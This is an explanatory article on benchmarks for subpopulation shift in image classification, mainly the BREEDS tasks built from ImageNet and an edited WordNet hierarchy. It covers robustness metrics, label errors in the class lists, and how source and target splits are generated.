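# Benchmarks for subpopulation shift in image classification

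## What subpopulation shift is and how it is measured

Subpopulation shift occurs when the kinds of examples that make up each class, or their proportions, differ between a classifier's training data and the data it later receives. For example, an image classifier might learn the class "dog" only from photographs of poodles and terriers, then receive a photograph of a Dalmatian. The correct answer is still "dog", and the photograph may be as sharp and well lit as any in the training set, but the breed is new. This example comes from *BREEDS* (2020), by Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, who built the best-known benchmarks for this situation from an existing collection of photographs.

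In this example, "dog" is a superclass, the broad class that the model has to predict. Poodle, terrier and Dalmatian are its subclasses, which the model does not have to name. The source domain consists of images of the training subclasses, and the target domain consists of images of the subclasses that the benchmark's designers held out. An unseen subclass is one that is missing from the labelled training data even though its superclass is present. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) states the exact condition that every superclass must have at least one subclass in each domain.

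Many of these benchmarks draw on ImageNet, a collection of photographs organised by WordNet, a database that links general English word meanings to more specific ones. The full collection, known as ImageNet-21K or ImageNet-22K, held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories in August 2014 (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Researchers more often use a subset of 1,000 classes, which the organisers of an annual recognition contest chose so that no class is a subcategory of another. The ImageNet website lists 1,281,167 training images for this subset, between 732 and 1,300 per class, and 50 validation images per class.

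No class in the 1,000-class set is an ancestor of another, so when a subclass such as "Dalmatian" is withheld, there is no general class "dog" in which its images could appear. The full collection doesn't prevent this overlap. In *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses*, Ridnik, Noy and colleagues (2021) show two photographs of cows, one labeled "cow" and the other "animal". They also point out that some classes contain ten images or fewer, and that the collection has no official division into training and validation images. Su and colleagues took 3,872 unseen subclasses from the full collection, far more than the smaller set could supply, but a benchmark of that kind has looser labels.

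### Changed weights and missing groups

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, describe both domains as mixtures of the same groups. With a_g and b_g for the weights of group g, the notation is:

P_source = Σ a_g P_g

P_target = Σ b_g P_g

Here P_g is the distribution of images and labels within group g, and each set of weights adds up to one. The two domains differ only in their weights and share the same P_g, so a photograph of a poodle looks the same in either domain.

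The proportions of subpopulations in the training and target data can differ in two ways. The training data might contain 90% poodles and 10% Dalmatians while the target data contains equal numbers of each, in which case the model still has a few Dalmatians to learn from. Or the training data might contain no Dalmatians at all. The BREEDS tasks create this second case, which is harder to address.

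Living-17, one of the four BREEDS tasks, has 17 superclasses of living things with four subclasses each. For "dog", the source domain contains bloodhounds and Pekinese, and the target domain contains Great Pyrenees and papillons. Each domain therefore has 34 subclasses. Yang and colleagues count 44,200 source images for training and validation, or 1,300 per subclass. So a_g is 1/34 for every source subclass and zero for every target subclass, while b_g is zero for every source subclass and 1/34 for every target subclass.

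Yang and colleagues define the aim under subpopulation shift as finding the model with the lowest expected loss under the worst possible target weights. This is the same as minimising the loss on the worst group, since a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term and the target weights may all fall on that group. If every group appears in the training data, a developer can estimate each group's loss and give more weight to the group that does worst. When a_g = 0, the group has no training examples to weight. Classifying Dalmatians correctly then depends on what visible features they share with poodles and terriers, and on whether the network has learned those features.

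Label shift and covariate shift, two older categories of dataset shift, fit the problem poorly. Under label shift, the label frequencies change but the distribution of images within each label stays the same, whereas new breeds change the distribution of images labeled "dog". Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. This holds for new breeds, since a Dalmatian is a dog in both domains, but the usual correction weights each training image by the ratio of its target probability to its source probability, which cannot make up for breeds missing from the training set. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) also gives a case, with over- and under-represented groups, where neither assumption applies.

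Papers define "subpopulation shift" differently. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) use the term only when every test group also occurs in training. They use "domain generalization" when the training and test groups are disjoint, as with tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training set. By that definition, the BREEDS tasks, which test on unseen subclasses, would not count as subpopulation shift. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, also define the term by changed group proportions, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) ties it to misleading features that correlate with the label. A result about "subpopulation shift" may therefore not apply to unseen subclasses.

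### Four basic types

Yang and colleagues sort the possibilities with a decomposition. They treat an image x as the product of core features, x_core, which belong to the label y, and attributes a, such as the background, which do not. Bayes' theorem then gives:

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y)

They assume that the first factor stays the same between training and test. Trouble can then enter through the attributes, in the second factor, or through the class frequencies, in the third. This yields four basic types, which real datasets often combine:

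- Spurious correlation. An attribute is much more common with one label than it is in general, P(a | y, x_core) ≫ P(a | x_core), but only in the training data. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, waterbirds mostly appear over water. The largest combination of bird and background has 3,498 of the 4,795 training images and the smallest has 56.
- Attribute imbalance. One attribute is much more common than another within the same class, P(a | y, x_core) ≫ P(a′ | y, x_core), and the test data evens them out. Chest X-rays with few patients from some demographic groups are an instance.
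- Class imbalance. One label far outnumbers another in training, P(y) ≫ P(y′). In skin-cancer data, benign cases greatly outnumber malignant ones.
- Attribute generalization. Some attribute never occurs with the class in training, P(a | y, x_core) = 0, yet it does occur in the test data.

Unseen subclasses belong under attribute generalization, and Yang and colleagues list Living-17 only there. They concede in an appendix that the fit is loose, because it is hard to say what the "attribute" would be. A water background can appear behind any species of bird, whereas being a Dalmatian is inseparable from being a dog, so no cat can have that attribute. The assumption that core features stay fixed is also less secure here than for backgrounds, because the network has to learn what a pug shares with a Great Pyrenees. The BREEDS split is also stricter than Yang and colleagues' definition, since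 its target domains contain only new subclasses, while the definition allows test data to contain familiar attributes alongside new ones.

Even so, the classification is useful in practice, because the training methods that Yang and colleagues compared consistently improved results on spurious correlation and class imbalance but not on attribute generalization.

### What the problem is not

Image corruption adds noise, blur or simulated fog to photographs of subclasses the model was trained on. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call such changes synthetic and contrast them with natural shifts, which involve only unmodified photographs. Across 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions, they found that robustness to synthetic changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Their tests did not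 hold out subclasses, so the results don't prove anything about new breeds, but they are a good reason not to substitute a corruption benchmark for one that measures subpopulation shift.

Changing the data source produces another kind of natural shift. ImageNetV2, for instance, is a new set of test images for the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet. Because the photographs are collected differently, it can be hard to tell which part of the change caused a drop in accuracy. Santurkar and colleagues took both domains from one dataset to keep such differences small.

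In zero-shot learning, the model has to recognise classes for which it had no training images, usually with the help of a description of each class. This adds to the list of possible answers, whereas subclass shift leaves the list unchanged.

Out-of-distribution detection is perhaps the easiest problem to confuse with subpopulation shift, since both involve something new in the image. A detector should flag inputs whose correct label is not one of the model's classes. Su and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that learns "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars, and "animal" from birds and cats. The model should label a ship "vehicle" and a deer "animal". A detector should flag a photograph of a mushroom, because neither label is correct, but flagging the ship would discard an answer that the model could have got right.

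### Measures of accuracy and robustness

Source accuracy is the share of new images from the training subclasses that a model assigns to the right superclass. Target accuracy is the same share for images from the held-out subclasses. The accuracy gap is source accuracy minus target accuracy, in percentage points. Relative accuracy, which Santurkar and colleagues use to compare training methods, is target accuracy divided by source accuracy.

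A ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers, trained on Living-17 had a source accuracy of 92.40% and a target accuracy of 58.22%, which is a gap of 34.2 points and a relative accuracy of 0.63. It misclassified about one image in 13 from familiar subclasses and more than two in five from new ones. The 95% confidence interval on the target accuracy is ±2.42 points, so a one-point difference between two models on this task means little.

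One model can be more robust than another when measured by the gap but less robust when measured by the ratio. The table shows two pairs of models, the first from Santurkar and colleagues and the second from Su and colleagues. Entity-13 and Non-living-26 are also BREEDS tasks. "Stylized" training replaces the textures in the images so that the network relies more on shape. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a newer type of network.

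| Task | Model | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | ResNet-18, standard training | 90.91 | 61.52 | 29.4 | 0.68 |
| Entity-13 | ResNet-18, stylized training | 76.85 | 50.18 | 26.7 | 0.65 |
| Non-living-26 | ResNet-50 | 84.0 | 45.3 | 38.6 | 0.54 |
| Non-living-26 | ViT-B/16 | 63.2 | 30.3 | 32.9 | 0.48 |

In each pair, the weaker classifier has both the smaller gap and the lower relative accuracy. The gap equals source accuracy times (1 − relative accuracy), so a model can have a smaller gap just because it is less accurate on the source domain. Relative accuracy can also mislead, because a model that guesses at random among 17 superclasses scores about 6% in both domains, which gives a gap of zero and a perfect relative accuracy of 1. Neither figure is very informative without the target accuracy.

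There is a subtler difficulty. Santurkar and colleagues found that among ordinary models relative accuracy tends to rise with source accuracy, so a high ratio may reflect nothing more than a better classifier. Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues introduced for ImageNet models in general, is an attempt to remove this influence. It asks how far a model's target accuracy lies above what its source accuracy would lead one to expect:

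effective robustness = target accuracy − β(source accuracy)

The function β is the usual trend between source and target accuracy across models without special robustness training. To estimate it, researchers convert the accuracies x of a set of reference models with the logit function, ln(x) − ln(1 − x), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. They then fit a straight line that predicts the converted target values from the converted source values, as described in *Interpreting CLIP* (2023). A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

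The transformer in the table has the smaller gap of the pair by almost 6 points, but its effective robustness is about −3 points. For the four convolutional networks that Su and colleagues trained on Non-living-26, the fitted line is roughly logit(target) = 0.48 × logit(source) − 0.96. At the transformer's source accuracy of 63.2%, the line predicts a target accuracy of about 33%, and the transformer reached 30.3%. Four models are far too few to support a conclusion (Taori and colleagues had 78 standard models to fit), and all four have source accuracies above 75%, so the line is extrapolated well beyond its data.

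They also warn that an intervention can raise effective robustness while lowering both source and target accuracy. They therefore recommend also reporting the change in target accuracy, which they call "relative robustness" (a different measure from relative accuracy). Stylized training on Entity-13 lowers target accuracy by 11.3 points.

Effective robustness is a reliable measure only when the trend it is calculated from holds. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports very tight linear fits for several shifts of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, with R² above 0.99 when the new test images come from a reproduction of the dataset. But *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant features can destroy the pattern and even reverse it, so that models with higher source accuracy do worse on the target. Researchers therefore have to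 check the trend for each benchmark and can't assume that a line fitted on ImageNetV2 applies to Living-17.

All of these figures average over subclasses. Worst-group accuracy is instead the lowest accuracy on any group. Pan and colleagues write it as min over g of Acc_g and pair it with adjusted accuracy, the unweighted mean over groups. Its meaning depends on how the groups are defined. If each superclass is one group, it becomes worst-class accuracy, and on Living-17 Yang and colleagues report only 27.7% for standard training. One could instead take the minimum over the 34 held-out subclasses, but with 50 test images each, a single subclass's accuracy can be off by about 14 points by chance, and the lowest of 34 such estimates will tend to fall below that subclass's true accuracy.

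## Building a class hierarchy suited to images

Target accuracy is a fair measure only if the held-out subclasses belong to the superclasses that the model learned. A Dalmatian plainly belongs to "dog", but people might disagree about whether a parking meter is a timepiece. Santurkar and colleagues had to settle such questions for hundreds of ImageNet classes. They started from WordNet, which already included every ImageNet class, and edited it by hand because it groups classes by word meaning rather than by appearance.

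### WordNet as a hierarchy of objects

Miller (1995) presented *WordNet* as a dictionary for computer programs. It groups English words into synsets, sets of synonyms that share one meaning, and links each noun synset to a more general one, its hypernym. For example, sugar maple links to maple, maple to tree, and tree to plant. Miller wrote that a noun usually has only one hypernym, so the links form a nearly tree-shaped hierarchy.

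A benchmark designer can follow these links upward from "Dalmatian" to a category as broad as the task requires, but many of the categories along the way are abstract. "Umbrella" and "roof" both come under "covering" because both cover something, but a model that has learned "covering" from photographs of roofs has no visual basis for applying it to an umbrella.

WordNet's top nodes are even more abstract. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, a 2014 paper on reusing trained networks, reports that 1,000 ImageNet classes fall under "entity", 997 under "physical entity", 958 under "object" and 949 under "whole". Superclasses from these levels would consist of one containing nearly every class and a few small ones. The first useful division is between "artifact", with 522 classes, and "living thing", with 410. The next node down, "organism", has the same 410 classes, so it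 doesn't divide them any further.

Depth is also a poor guide to how specific a category is. Santurkar and colleagues note that the subtree under "dog" is 25 times as large as the one under "cat", since WordNet divides dogs much more finely. If a designer took every node at one fixed depth, a model might have to tell a narrow group of dogs from all flowers.

Finally, a synset can have several parents. Researchers use a version of WordNet already simplified to a tree for some experiments and the full graph for others, as *Hypernym Bias* (2025) does. With the full graph, one photograph may belong to two superclasses, and a classifier that picks either would be right.

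WordNet also contains factual errors. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025), a study of how well vision-language models handle class hierarchies, points out that WordNet lists the indigo bunting as a finch, when it is in the cardinal family. Such errors affect a benchmark only if they put a class in the wrong superclass. This one does not affect Entity-30, which places the indigo bunting in the superclass "passerine", along with both finches and cardinals.

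### Automatic clustering

Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, had already derived broad classes from WordNet automatically. Their bottom-up method merges all leaves that share a parent, treats the parent as a new leaf, and repeats. It can produce 18 sets of labels, and they used those with 918, 753, 486, 79 and 9 classes. Their top-down method cuts the tree at a fixed distance from the root, and they used it to make a set of 127 classes.

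Neither method corrects the uneven depth. Of the 127 top-down classes, 65 are unchanged ImageNet classes, while the other 62 are broader nodes that each combine many classes. This hardly mattered to Huh and colleagues, who wanted to know what kind of labels a network needs for pretraining. A network pretrained on the 127 classes and then trained further scored 55.5 on a standard object detection task, compared with 58.3 for one pretrained on all 1,000.

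The same labels, however, work badly for a benchmark of subclass shift. Santurkar and colleagues examined a bottom-up version with 36 superclasses, in which "organism" covers all animals and "produce" covers only things like squashes and strawberries. Replacing some animals with others is a far bigger change than replacing one squash with another, so we would learn little about a model from a low score on "organism" and a high one on "produce".

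The superclasses also overlap. "Covering" and "commodity" share 49 ImageNet classes, including bow tie, diaper, jersey and knee pad. A model that called a bow tie a commodity could be marked wrong for a correct answer.

### The BREEDS edits

Santurkar and colleagues edited WordNet according to two principles. Nodes should group things by their visual characteristics and not by abstract relations such as function, and nodes of similar specificity should lie at the same distance from the root. They therefore put "dog" at the same level as "cat" and "flower", despite the size of the dog subtree. They used four operations:

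- Collapse node: remove a node and connect each of its parents to each of its children. This takes out a redundant level.
- Insert node above: give a node a dummy parent, which pushes it one level further from the root.
- Delete node: remove a node and all its links. This is for abstract nodes such as "covering".
- Add edge: connect a node to a parent. This finds a new place for the children of a deleted node.

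The small hierarchy below is invented, but it has all three of WordNet's structural faults. Names after a colon are subclasses.

```
entity
├── organism
│   ├── flower: daisy, orchid
│   └── carnivore
│       ├── cat: Persian cat, Siamese cat
│       └── canine
│           └── dog: poodle, Dalmatian
└── artifact
    ├── covering
    │   ├── umbrella
    │   └── roof: thatch, tile roof
    ├── structure
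    │   ├── roof (the same node as above)
    │   └── fence: stone wall, picket fence
    └── clothing
        └── accessory: necklace, mitten
```

Suppose the designer wants every superclass to be three steps from "entity". "Cat" already is, but "dog" is four steps away. Collapsing "canine" connects "dog" directly to "carnivore" and removes the extra step. "Flower" is only two steps away, so the designer inserts a dummy node above it to add one.

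"Covering" is too abstract to keep. Collapsing it would connect "umbrella" and "roof" to "artifact", which is no more visual a category. Deleting it removes both links. "Roof" still has its other parent, "structure", so the deletion also solves the problem of double parentage. "Umbrella" now has no parent at all, and the designer adds an edge from "accessory". The result is:

```
entity
├── organism
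│   ├── (dummy node)
│   │   └── flower: daisy, orchid
│   └── carnivore
│       ├── cat: Persian cat, Siamese cat
│       └── dog: poodle, Dalmatian
└── artifact
    ├── structure
    │   ├── roof: thatch, tile roof
    │   └── fence: stone wall, picket fence
    └── clothing
        └── accessory: necklace, mitten, umbrella
```

All six categories on the third level are now about equally specific, and every node has one parent. The real BREEDS hierarchy separates umbrellas and roofs in much the same way, with "umbrella" under "accessory" and "tile roof" under "man-made structure" in Entity-13.

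The operations are mechanical, but deciding where to apply them requires judgement, for example that "covering" is too abstract and "accessory" is not. Santurkar and colleagues made these judgements by going through the hierarchy themselves, and they left out a number of ImageNet classes that had no natural place in it. Anyone can inspect their decisions in the edited hierarchy. It is a text file in which each line names a parent and a child, according to *Creating BREEDS subpopulation shift benchmarks*, a guide to the software library "robustness".

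### Errors in the published class lists

Santurkar and colleagues also published the subclasses of all four tasks. Most of the groupings are sensible, but the lists contain some doubtful ones:

| Task | Superclass | Training subclasses | Held-out subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-30 | footwear | clog, Loafer, maillot, running shoe | sandal, knee pad, cowboy boot, Christmas stocking |
| Entity-30 | fruit | strawberry, pineapple, jackfruit, Granny Smith | buckeye, corn, ear, acorn |
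| Entity-30 | carnivore | black-footed ferret, basenji, Bedlington terrier, Italian greyhound | Boston bull, Shih-Tzu, otterhound, flat-coated retriever |
| Non-living-26 | digital computer | laptop, desktop computer | notebook, hand-held computer |
| Non-living-26 | timepiece | digital watch, stopwatch | parking meter, digital clock |
| Non-living-26 | bus | trolleybus, minibus | school bus, recreational vehicle |

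ImageNet has two classes called "maillot", one for dancers' tights and one for a woman's one-piece swimsuit, and neither is footwear. According to the *leotards* entry in HyperDic, an online dictionary with WordNet's data, the dancers' maillot is a kind of tights, and tights are a kind of hosiery, together with socks and stockings. This is probably how maillot ended up grouped with shoes. The link makes sense in a dictionary, but it means that a quarter of the training images for "footwear" come from a class of garments that cover the legs or the whole body.

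A class placed in the wrong category causes a different problem in each domain. In the source domain, "maillot" is labeled as footwear, so the network trains on misleading examples, which may affect its predictions for every other kind of clothing. In the target domain, "knee pad" is labeled as footwear, so a model that has learned what shoes look like loses accuracy when it correctly classifies a knee pad as something else. Both errors make the task harder for reasons unrelated to robustness.

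The fruit example is less clear-cut, since corn kernels and acorns are fruits to a botanist. But zucchini, cucumber and several squashes are also botanical fruits, and Entity-30 puts them under "vegetable", so the task mixes botanical and culinary definitions. None of the four held-out fruits looks much like a strawberry or a pineapple either, which conflicts with the principle of grouping by appearance.

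Other superclasses depart from that principle too. In Non-living-26, "dwelling" uses palaces and monasteries for training and mobile homes and yurts for testing, which have little in common except that people live in them. Entity-30 includes "tool" and "home appliance". Huh and colleagues had found that a network trained on fine-grained classes was much better at naming the broad class than the individual subclasses for "mammal", "fruit" and "bird", whose subclasses look alike, but had no such advantage with tools and home appliances. A model may therefore score low on "home appliance" only because appliances such as toasters and vacuum cleaners do not look alike.

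Seven of the eight subclasses in the carnivore row are dogs, and the eighth is a ferret. Moving "dog" to the right level of the hierarchy does not reduce the number of breeds beneath it, so subclasses drawn at random from "carnivore" are still mostly dogs. The model never has to generalize from dogs to bears or cats, which probably makes the superclass easier than one with a wider range of carnivores.

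Near-synonyms also make a task too easy. Non-living-26 trains on "laptop" and tests on "notebook". WordNet defines a laptop as "a portable computer small enough to use in your lap" and a notebook as "a small compact portable computer". In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the training images of both classes. It labeled 44.6% of the laptop images "notebook" and 35.8% "laptop". It labeled 65.8% of the notebook images "notebook" and 17.2% "laptop". Half the target images for "digital computer" thus show a kind of object that also appears in the training data under another name, so a classifier's accuracy on them is really source accuracy.

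Entity-13 does the same with "corn" in the source domain and "ear" (the ear of a cereal plant such as maize) in the target domain. Entity-30 has both classes in the target domain, so they don't leak anything from training, but corn then makes up as much as half of the test of "fruit".

These labeling problems make scores for individual superclasses much less reliable than overall accuracy. Each subclass has 50 test images, so each subclass accounts for 1/120 of the target accuracy on Entity-30 and 1/52 on Non-living-26. A model that always got "knee pad" wrong would lose 0.8 points overall on Entity-30, but 25 points on "footwear". On Non-living-26, suppose a strict reader objected to six held-out classes: parking meter, recreational vehicle, mobile home, police van (under "car"), and tractor and forklift (both under "truck"). Even if a model got all of those images wrong and would have got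 them all right under better labels, the correction would add only 11.5 points to its target accuracy. The ResNet-50 that Su and colleagues trained had a gap of 38.6 points on this task, so misfiled classes can't explain most of the gap, and near-synonyms make it smaller.

### Label errors inherited from ImageNet

Even with a correct hierarchy, some photographs would still be mislabeled. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, trace many of these errors to the way ImageNet's creators collected the images. The creators searched the web for the name of each class, often adding the name of its parent, as in "whippet dog", and asked paid annotators which of the resulting images contained an object of that class. The annotators did not know what the other classes were. Someone asked to find one breed of terrier will probably accept a plausible terrier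 of another breed, without knowing that ImageNet has 24 terrier breeds.

This procedure worked worst for overlapping classes. The annotators saw the same name, "maillot", for both maillot classes, and overlapping Wikipedia links for laptops and notebooks. When Tsipras and colleagues asked new annotators about such pairs, the annotators often accepted both labels for the same image. For some pairs, no model distinguished the two classes much better than chance.

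In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled the ImageNet validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. A third of the images deserved more than one label, and 3.8% showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) reviewed 269 wild-animal classes with ecologists and found that 11.5% lacked a clear definition and 11.9% overlapped with another class.

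The BREEDS tasks take their test images from the same validation set, so they inherit these errors, but the 12% figure does not apply directly because many of the mislabeled images still belong to the correct superclass. Kisel and colleagues had an expert check the validation images labeled "black-footed ferret" and found that only one in fifty showed the species, while 80% showed domestic ferrets. Entity-30 places this class under "carnivore", which is also correct for domestic ferrets. Similarly, all the validation images labeled "canoe" show kayaks, which are also boats.

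Other mistakes do cross the boundary. "Tiger cat" supplies half the training images for "domestic cat" in Living-17, and many of those images show actual tigers. OpenCLIP classified 23.8% of the "tiger cat" training images as tigers, which Kisel and colleagues consider a fair estimate. If they are right, about 12% of the training images for "domestic cat" show tigers.

Photographs with several objects may cause more trouble than wrong names. Tsipras and colleagues found objects from at least two ImageNet classes in 2,156 of 10,000 validation images, and in 650 of these most annotators chose a different main object from the one in the label. One of their examples is the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet that often appears in photographs with a military uniform. In Entity-13, military uniforms are in the training data for "garment" and pickelhauben are in the test data for "accessory". If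 a model classifies a test photograph containing both as "garment", it has correctly identified the uniform, but the benchmark counts the answer as a failure to generalise.

Duplicates are a smaller problem. Kisel and colleagues confirmed that 797 validation images are pixel-for-pixel copies of training images, always under a different class. If the two classes belong to the same superclass but to different domains, the benchmark tests the model on a photograph it was trained on.

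### Hierarchies built with language models

Santurkar and colleagues edited their hierarchy before language models could help much. Such models can now check a hierarchy link by link. *The LLM Bottleneck* describes a revision of WordNet-based hierarchies using Wikipedia and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The revision revealed the misplaced indigo bunting. It also removed "tusker", which WordNet lists directly under "mammal" although it is only a colloquial name for an elephant.

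In *LLM as Dataset Analyst*, Luo, An and colleagues (2024) went further and had models propose the groups. One model writes a detailed caption for each image. A language model reads batches of captions and suggests dimensions along which the images differ, such as location or action, and then possible attributes within each, such as "water" or "grass". Next it repeatedly sorts the captions by attribute. If it puts the same caption under different attributes, it revises the list by merging redundant attributes or adding missing ones. Finally, it assigns every image one attribute per dimension.

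This approach needs no existing hierarchy and can find groups that ImageNet's labels do not record, such as dogs in water. But these groups are mostly circumstances that any class might share, not kinds of dog. The quality of the groups also depends on the dimension used to sort the images. The method scored 0.988 when it sorted a simple image collection by type of object, but 0.705 when it sorted photographs of human activities by location. If a designer held out such groups as unseen subclasses, sorting errors would put some of their images into the training set.

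Another option is to cluster the classes by the outputs of a trained classifier, which takes only minutes. The resulting superclasses would be visually coherent, at least by that classifier's measure. This is a drawback for a robustness benchmark, because the test would favour models whose outputs reflect the same similarities.

A hierarchy made by people does not depend on the models under test, and human annotators have at least looked at its subclass labels. It does not have to follow BREEDS closely. *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* (2025) calls WordNet's hierarchy noisy and inconsistent, and simplifies it to three levels with 20 basic, 127 intermediate and 505 fine-grained classes. Like BREEDS, it drops abstract nodes such as "whole", but it also drops every branch with fewer than three levels. This removes almost half of ImageNet's classes, whereas BREEDS uses dummy nodes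 to keep shallow branches.

People and models may get the best results by working together. In an earlier case study that Volkov and colleagues describe, trained annotators reviewed difficult images on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them, and accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time. Newer models would probably do better, but the study supports having people and models check each other. A model could easily flag "knee pad" under "footwear", and a person could correct it by changing a line in the hierarchy file. Deciding whether to make the correction is harder, because new class lists would make future scores incomparable with those researchers have published since 2020.

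## Turning the hierarchy into training and test sets

Once the hierarchy is ready, a short program can turn it into a benchmark. Santurkar and colleagues give the procedure as pseudocode, and the robustness library implements it in the function `get_superclasses`. The function's five main parameters correspond to the steps below.

1. Choose a root. The `ancestor` parameter takes the ID of a node, such as "living thing", and restricts the search to the branch below it. If the user leaves it empty, the root is "entity" and the search covers the whole hierarchy.
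2. Choose a depth and collect the superclasses. The `level` parameter is the number of steps from "entity". Every node at that depth in the chosen branch is a candidate superclass.
3. Drop the candidates that are too small. A superclass stays only if at least `Nsubclasses` ImageNet classes lie below it. If the user gives no number, the function uses the size of the smallest superclass.
4. Sample the subclasses. With `balanced` set to True, the function picks the same number of ImageNet classes at random from every superclass. With False, the numbers can differ.
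5. Divide each sample into two disjoint halves, one for the source domain and one for the target domain. The `split` parameter determines how: "rand", "good" or "bad". If it is None, all the subclasses stay together and the result is an ordinary classification task with no shift.
6. Relabel every image with its superclass. A photograph that ImageNet labels "brown bear" now has the label "bear", and the model never receives the original label.

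`Nsubclasses` sets both the minimum size in step 3 and the sample size in step 4. Raising it makes the superclasses more varied but usually leaves fewer of them.

The source and target domains both keep ImageNet's split into training and validation images. A researcher trains the model on the source training images, measures source accuracy on the source validation images, and measures target accuracy on the target validation images. The basic test does not use the target training images, but Santurkar and colleagues used them for comparison, for example to retrain a model's last layer. There are no separate images for tuning, so anyone who needs them has to set aside part of the source training set.

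### The four standard tasks

Santurkar and colleagues generated four tasks in this way. The number in each name is the number of superclasses.

| Task | Root | Level | Subclasses per superclass | Subclasses per domain | Source training images (at most) | Test images per domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | entity | 3 | 20 | 130 | 169,000 | 6,500 |
| Entity-30 | entity | 4 | 8 | 120 | 156,000 | 6,000 |
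| Living-17 | living thing | 5 | 4 | 34 | 44,200 | 1,700 |
| Non-living-26 | non-living thing | 5 | 4 | 52 | 67,600 | 2,600 |

The last three columns follow from the others, given that an ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images and exactly 50 validation images.

For Living-17, the program selects the 17 superclasses that are five steps below "entity" in the "living thing" branch and contain at least four ImageNet classes. Taking four subclasses from each gives 68 ImageNet classes, split into 34 per domain. With 50 validation images per subclass, each domain has 1,700 test images, 100 per superclass.

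The superclass "bear" shows what the model has to do:

| Domain | Subclasses of "bear" | Training images (at most) | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | sloth bear, American black bear | 2,600 | 100 |
| Target | ice bear, brown bear | 2,600 | 100 |

"Ice bear" is ImageNet's name for the polar bear, so a model trained only on two dark-furred species must recognise a white one. The brown bear is probably much easier, since it looks a lot like the American black bear. If the random draw had put the polar bear in the source domain in place of the American black bear, the model would have seen a white bear in training, and both held-out species would have been dark.

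A subclass in the source domain of one task can be in the target domain of another. African chameleons are in the source domain of Entity-13, as reptiles, but in the target domains of Entity-30 and Living-17, as lizards. A model trained on Entity-13 has therefore learned from some of the images that other tasks hold out, so a fair test on those tasks has to start with a new model.

### Random, good and bad splits

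All four tasks use random splits. To find out how much the choice of split matters, Santurkar and colleagues also made easier and harder splits, using distance in the hierarchy as a guide to similarity. Subclasses in the source and target domains share a parent in the easier "good" splits and lie further apart in the tree in the harder "bad" splits.

Suppose the superclass is "carnivore", with two branches:

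```
carnivore
├── dog: poodle, Dalmatian
└── cat: Persian cat, Siamese cat
```

A good split might train on poodles and Persian cats and test on Dalmatians and Siamese cats. Each held-out subclass is then two steps from a training subclass, up to the shared parent and down again. A bad split would train on both dog breeds and test on both cat breeds. The path from a Siamese cat to the nearest training subclass would then take four steps, through "cat", "carnivore" and "dog". The model would have to label a cat "carnivore" after seeing only dogs.

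There are six ways to choose two of these four subclasses for training. Four of them put a dog and a cat in both the training and test sets, and the other two separate the dogs from the cats, so a random split of this superclass would be "good" two times out of three. Larger superclasses have many more possible splits, and a random one will usually leave some held-out subclasses with a close relative in training and others without.

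Santurkar and colleagues ran the comparison on Entity-13 and Entity-30, whose superclasses are broad enough to have several branches. Their results, which they plotted without giving exact figures, follow a clear pattern:

- Source accuracy was about the same for all three kinds of split.
- Target accuracy varied widely and was lowest for the bad split.
- After the researchers retrained the last layer on images from the target domain, target accuracy was similar for all three.

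The unchanged source accuracy rules out the explanation that the bad split merely produces a harder training task. The models learned their training subclasses equally well with each split, and only the relation between those subclasses and the held-out ones changed.

The retraining result suggests that the failure lies in the last layer. Retraining changes only that layer, so the rest of the network must already have been computing features that could separate the new subclasses by superclass. In the carnivore example, the network would have features that distinguish cats from birds, but its last layer would not have learned to connect them with "carnivore". However, retraining requires labelled images of the new subclasses, so the recovered accuracy is not accuracy on unseen subclasses.

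Tree distance is only a rough measure of visual similarity. Any two subclasses with the same parent are two steps apart, whether or not they look alike. If all the subclasses of a superclass share one parent, tree distance can't distinguish between possible splits, even when one would leave the only white bear out of the training set. Errors in the hierarchy also affect the splits, since a misplaced class has the wrong distance to other classes.

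### What the design holds constant

The design's main advantage is that it takes both domains from one dataset, which keeps differences in data collection small. Santurkar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that statistical bias in collection can badly skew a test set. The subclasses are also listed, so anyone can see exactly which ones changed.

The images also changed in ways that list does not describe. Photographs of polar bears often contain snow or ice, which is rare in photographs of sloth bears. When a model misclassifies a polar bear, the cause might be the white fur, the white background or both. The design controls for the source of the photographs but not for the surroundings typical of each subclass. This is realistic for someone who wants to know how a classifier will perform on new species in practice, but it makes the reason for an error harder to find.

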